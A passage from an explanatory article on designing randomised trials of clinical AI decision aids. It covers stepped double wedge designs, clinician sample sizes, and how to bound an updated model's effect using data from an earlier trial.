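Randomising clinicians to have the advice always or never avoids this bias and gives the global effect, but it cannot separate the other three effects. Wang and Baiocchi therefore propose a stepped double wedge design, in which some clinicians always have the advice, some never do, some start at different times and some stop at different times. The table shows four of the groups in a three-period trial, with invented results that match the earlier example.

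| Clinicians | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Survival in period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | On | On | On | 70.6% |
| Never | Off | Off | Off | 63% |
| Start in period 3 | Off | Off | On | 72% |
| Stop in period 3 | On | On | Off | 61% |

Comparing the groups in the last column gives all four effects. Other clinicians start or stop in period 2, which allows the same comparisons earlier. Because all groups treat patients during the same period, a bad winter or a new antibiotic policy affects them equally. In an ordinary stepped wedge trial, clinicians start using the system at different times but never stop, so the trial cannot measure what they do after losing it.

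The main drawback of the new design is that it needs many clinicians. A longer trial has more starting and stopping times, which leaves fewer clinicians in each group. In Wang and Baiocchi's simulations of growing reliance, the design needed more than about 175 clinicians to estimate the global effect more accurately than randomising decisions did, even when past exposure had a strong influence. When the influence was weak, it needed about 3,700. With fewer clinicians, the design was still unbiased, but chance error outweighed that advantage.

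Few trials are that large. The median number of decision-makers was 89 in Wang and Baiocchi's review of 274 trials, only 51 of which dealt with repeated exposure. Three-quarters of the trials took place in a laboratory or used vignettes, where habits have little time to form. For a hospital that mainly wants to estimate the global effect, randomising clinicians to always or never usually makes better use of a limited number of people.

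Such a trial still needs control clinicians who have never used the system. In the Kenyan trial of AI Consult, about half of the controls had probably used the tool until shortly before the trial. For them, the trial compared keeping the tool with losing it, which gives the global effect minus the skilling effect. This comparison underestimates the tool's benefit if they had learned from it and overestimates the benefit if they had come to depend on it.

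The double wedge also assumes that clinicians do not influence one another, which is unlikely to hold when colleagues on the same ward start and stop at different times. Researchers could randomise whole wards or hospitals to each schedule, but they would then need many of them. The design also assumes that the software stays the same throughout the trial, but developers often update it.

### What a trial says about the next version

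A developer who improves a model after a trial can rarely afford to repeat the trial. Chen and Oberst (2025) show in *Just Trial Once* how to use the old trial to calculate a range for the new model's effect. The trial contains relevant outcomes for patients to whom both versions would give the same output. For patients to whom no arm of the trial would have given the new model's output, the range has to allow for any possible outcome.

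Suppose a developer makes an alert more accurate by raising its threshold. In an invented trial population of 1,000, neither version flags 700 patients, of whom 630 survive. Only the old version flags another 100. Their survival was 74% with the alert and 76% in the control arm, so 76 would be expected to survive under the new version. Both versions flag the remaining 200, of whom 140 survived with the old alert. If clinicians respond at least as well to the more accurate version, at least 630 + 76 + 140 = 846 patients would survive, compared with 844 under the old version. The total would be at most 906, if all 200 flagged patients survived.

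If the developer had lowered the threshold instead, the new version would flag patients who had received no alert in either arm. The trial would provide no data on how these patients would fare with an alert, so the range would have to allow for all of them dying or all surviving. Small changes that remove alerts are therefore much easier to evaluate than changes that add them.

The method requires two assumptions about how clinicians respond. The first is that the same output from a better-performing model never leads to a worse outcome, because clinicians have at least as much reason to trust it. This could fail if clinicians trust a more accurate model so much that they stop catching its remaining errors. The second is that when the model gives no alert, clinicians act as if there were no model. This could fail if they are reassured by the absence of an alert, or if long use has changed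 their unaided decisions.

A trial that includes two models can test both assumptions by comparing patients for whom the models gave the same output. If those patients do worse with the better-performing model, the first assumption is false. If patients who received no alert have different outcomes under the two models, the second is false. Chen and Oberst recommend including several models in a trial partly because it allows these tests, although passing them doesn't prove that either assumption will hold for a future model.

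They also warn against choosing an update by accuracy. In their simulation, one new model predicts disease correctly 62.5% of the time and another only 47.5%, but survival is 48% with the first and 71% with the second. Many of the more accurate model's alerts are for the most obvious cases, which clinicians are already watching, so each alert raises survival by only about 10 percentage points. The other model's alerts are for patients clinicians would have missed, and each raises survival by about 50 points.

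*Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness* (2026) extends this approach to models whose performance is not known in advance. Developers often must estimate performance from limited data, particularly for small groups of patients, and the uncertainty in those estimates should widen the range.

Another option is to run a smaller new trial. *Data reuse enables cost-efficient randomized trials of medical AI models* (2025) proposes dividing patients by whether the old and new models agree, and reusing data from the earlier trial. If the models agree on 80% of patients, most of the uncertainty about the update concerns the other 20%. But the proposal defines a model's effect by the outcome of the decision it selects, which leaves out how clinicians respond. McLaughlin and Spiess note that people's response to a recommendation may depend on the whole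 algorithm behind it, so an update could change outcomes even for patients whose recommendation stayed the same.
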